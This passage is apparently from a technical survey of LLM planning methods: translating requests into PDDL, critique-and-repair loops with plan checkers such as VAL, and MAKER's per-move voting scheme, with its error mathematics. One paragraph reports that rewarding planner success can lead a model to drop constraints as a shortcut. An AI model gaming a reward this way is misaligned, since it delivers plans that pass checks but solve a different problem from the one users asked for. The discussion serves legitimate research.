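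On a set that included Blocksworld problems, the system accepted half of GPT-4.1-mini's translations, but only 27% of the model's translations had the right meaning. It accepted all 59 of GPT-5.5's translations, four of which described a different problem. Claude Opus 4.7 got all 60 right after repairs. Translation has clearly improved. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier results in which over 96% of translations had valid syntax but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning.

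Problems with durations, quantities and something to minimise were harder. The system accepted 98% of GPT-5.5's translations of these, but only 7% matched the reference. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison required the same facts and the same objective, so it could count an equivalent translation as a mismatch. Other mismatches matter. In one problem, a rover had to deliver a soil sample while recharging as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini's translation included the delivery but left out the instruction to minimise recharging, and the system accepted it. A planner could then return a valid plan with needless recharging.

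The second language model was a poor safeguard. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts on GPT-4.1-mini's translations by hand, they agreed with 13. Three of the 12 translations it had accepted did not match the request.

Rewarding a model whenever the planner succeeds can encourage such errors, because dropping a constraint may be the easiest way to succeed. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using only feedback from a planner, and designed the training to discourage this shortcut. The model produced a working plan for 70.8% of PlanBench problems, but a plan that was also faithful to the request for only 66.3%, so about one in 16 of its working plans solved a different problem.

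### Returning errors for repair

In the second approach, the model writes the plan itself and a program checks it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a general version of this loop:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Several critics examine it. Some test whether it is correct, as the plan checker VAL does for PDDL problems. Others judge qualities such as style, and these critics can be language models.
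3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until every critic that tests correctness accepts it or the system runs out of rounds.

Any plan that passes is correct according to the description the critics use, so an error in that description can let a bad plan through. The loop also doesn't guarantee a plan, because the model may never propose a correct one.

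Early results with GPT-4 show this limit. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports a test of GPT-4 on 50 problems it had previously failed in each of three domains. With error messages from VAL, it solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems, after an average of 3.7 rounds of feedback, and 70% of the delivery problems. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the problems are disguised. VAL checks disguised problems just as well as ordinary ones, so the failures must have come from GPT-4's proposals.

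A stronger model benefits more from a checker. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview alone solved 23.6% of Blocksworld problems that require at least 20 steps, and 98.2% within seven rounds when they added a checker. Some of this gain comes from making more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 23.6% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed 85% of the time, provided that a checker could recognise a correct one. Repeated attempts without feedback would probably do worse, because some problems are harder than others.

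The content of the feedback matters too. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) compares several kinds of error message in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. Models repaired plans much better when the message included the location of the error, the faulty command and the commands that were possible then. Giving the location without the possible commands was not enough. In the four rooms, the model might learn from such a message that it can't enter D at step 2 and can only go back to B. Part of the benefit may be that the model has less to keep track of, since a list of possible commands reveals a lot about the current state.

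Feedback is less informative when the mistake comes long before the error appears. In Sokoban, a checker can report that the twentieth push is impossible, but a legal fifth push may have already made the puzzle unsolvable. The model no longer has to find illegal moves, but it still needs search backtracking to work out which choice to change.

The checker also has to be reliable. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring puzzles when it checked its own answers than on its first attempt, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes how a checker can reject a valid plan, the model can damage it during the repair, and the checker can then accept the damaged version. More rounds of checking and repair can therefore make plans worse even as a larger share of them pass the check.

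### One call for every move

The third approach addresses the errors that build up when one model carries out a long plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) presented MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Each agent in MAKER is a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and handles a single move:

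1. The software gives the agent the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The agent sees nothing else of the history.
2. The agent replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards the reply if it exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format. It also discards any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.
4. The software collects more replies to the same prompt until one answer has three more votes than any other.
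5. It passes the winning move and position to the next agent.

The prompt contains a complete strategy for the puzzle, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move, so the agents don't have to plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test execution separately from the ability to find one. They add that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one.

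A short program could also print the solution, as Lawsen showed for 15 disks, so the experiment is interesting as a test of how reliably a language model can carry out a long procedure. The models Apple tested wrote the whole solution at once and failed at 8 or 10 disks, even when the prompt included a method. When the researchers added disks in MAKER's tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same, presumably because each agent sees only one position, however long the full solution is.

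### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes split among several answers do less harm. The software stops when one answer is k votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains n wrong votes, it must contain n + k right ones, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Now replace every right vote with a wrong one and every wrong vote with a right one. The wrong answer then wins, and the probability of the new sequence is pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever n is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer is also (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win overall. Since one of the two answers must eventually win, the chance that it is the right one is

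P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The chance of getting all s moves right is Pˢ. The table shows the results for p = 99% and 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single reply) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each additional vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so a puzzle 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success. The software also needs fairly few votes, because most of them agree. With p = 99% and k = 4, it needs an average of about 4.1 per move, or 4.3 million for the whole puzzle.

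GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than this example assumes, with an error rate on the order of 1 in 1,000 for replies of normal length. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle with a lead of two and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three, the lead MAKER used.

The size of the pieces also affects the cost. If each agent had to write several moves, two replies would count as the same answer only if every move matched. According to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, at 99% accuracy per move, giving each agent 100 moves instead of one would multiply the total cost by about 2.7, and giving each agent 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000.

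### When the same mistake keeps winning

The formula assumes that the votes on a move are independent and that every move has the same error rate. If the model tends to make the same mistake at a particular position, more votes don't help. Suppose it is right only 40% of the time at one position. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the right move to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. One such position is enough to ruin a million-move solution, even if the model's average accuracy is very high.

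Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors recurred at the same positions by running the model twice on 10,000 random positions. It never got the same position wrong both times. This rules out errors that always occur at the same positions, but the sample was too small to detect a few difficult ones. In the full run, the first two replies were both wrong more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent. Discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced these cases. The error rate rose to about 10% in replies longer than about 700 tokens, where the reasoning was often confused and circular.

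One position needed 18 votes before the right answer won. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, but some agents misread the bottom disk of a peg as the top one and moved disk 13 instead. Both wrong answers that the researchers show contained all 20 disks and had the right format, so the software did not discard them. A simple check of the rules would have caught the illegal move.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that correlated errors can limit the accuracy of majority voting, however many agents vote. According to its formula, if each agent is right 99% of the time and the hidden factors behind their votes have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of agents will choose the wrong answer about once in 2,000 decisions. A system with that error rate would almost certainly fail over a million moves.

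In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found much stronger evidence of repeated mistakes in Checker Jumping. They gave each agent one move and used the same voting rule with a lead of three. The table shows how often two reasoning models completed the puzzle at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves required | One reply per move | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% |
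| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |

GPT-5.2 always failed with 15 checkers but nearly always succeeded with 16, so length alone can't explain its failures. With 15, it was wrong more than half the time at some positions and almost always right at the others. Most of o4-mini's errors came from updating the board rather than choosing the move, and both models tended to add or drop a checker in a long row of the same colour. This resembles the counting problem in SokoBench's corridors. Different models had trouble at different positions, so combining votes from several models might help.

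Pushkin and Abbé's own method has the model predict the next eight moves when the first votes disagree, and combines predictions that start from the current and previous positions. With GPT-5.2, it solved all the puzzles with 13 to 16 checkers and 80% of those with 17. At 17 checkers, it used about 44 million tokens per solution, compared with 2 million for voting alone. Looking ahead gave the models a chance to detect and correct a wrong board, which they couldn't do when they saw each move in isolation.

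### Moves that look right but lead to a dead end

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is a bad plan. Suppose the door between B and C in the four-room problem locks permanently behind the agent. The agent has to fetch the key from A first, but C is closer to the goal. If 70% of replies choose C and 30% choose A, voting until one answer leads by three will choose C 93% of the time. The agents that follow could not reach D, even if they updated the state perfectly and made only legal moves.

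Even if the agent could go back from C to B, the vote would probably favour C again because the state would be the same as before. MAKER gives each agent the previous move, but it keeps no record of rejected choices and has no procedure for returning to an earlier decision, so it doesn't do any search backtracking. An agent could avoid the trap by working out the whole plan before choosing its move, but then each call would involve the same search as the original problem.

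Checker Jumping has dead ends, but Pushkin and Abbé use a prompt that lists the patterns of checkers that make the puzzle unsolvable. They also tell the models that any legal move that doesn't create one of these patterns is correct, so the models only have to compare each possible move with the list. No list this simple covers every dead end in Sokoban, so the agents would have to look ahead for themselves there.

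Models could vote on how to divide a problem as well as on how to carry out each part. Meyerson and colleagues tried this with multiplication. GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways of splitting each problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals, and repeated the process until the parts were small enough to solve. With enough votes, the system solved all the tested problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a step toward models finding the method themselves, but multiplication has well-known methods and no irreversible moves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether voting would choose a good division when the most obvious one leads to a dead end.
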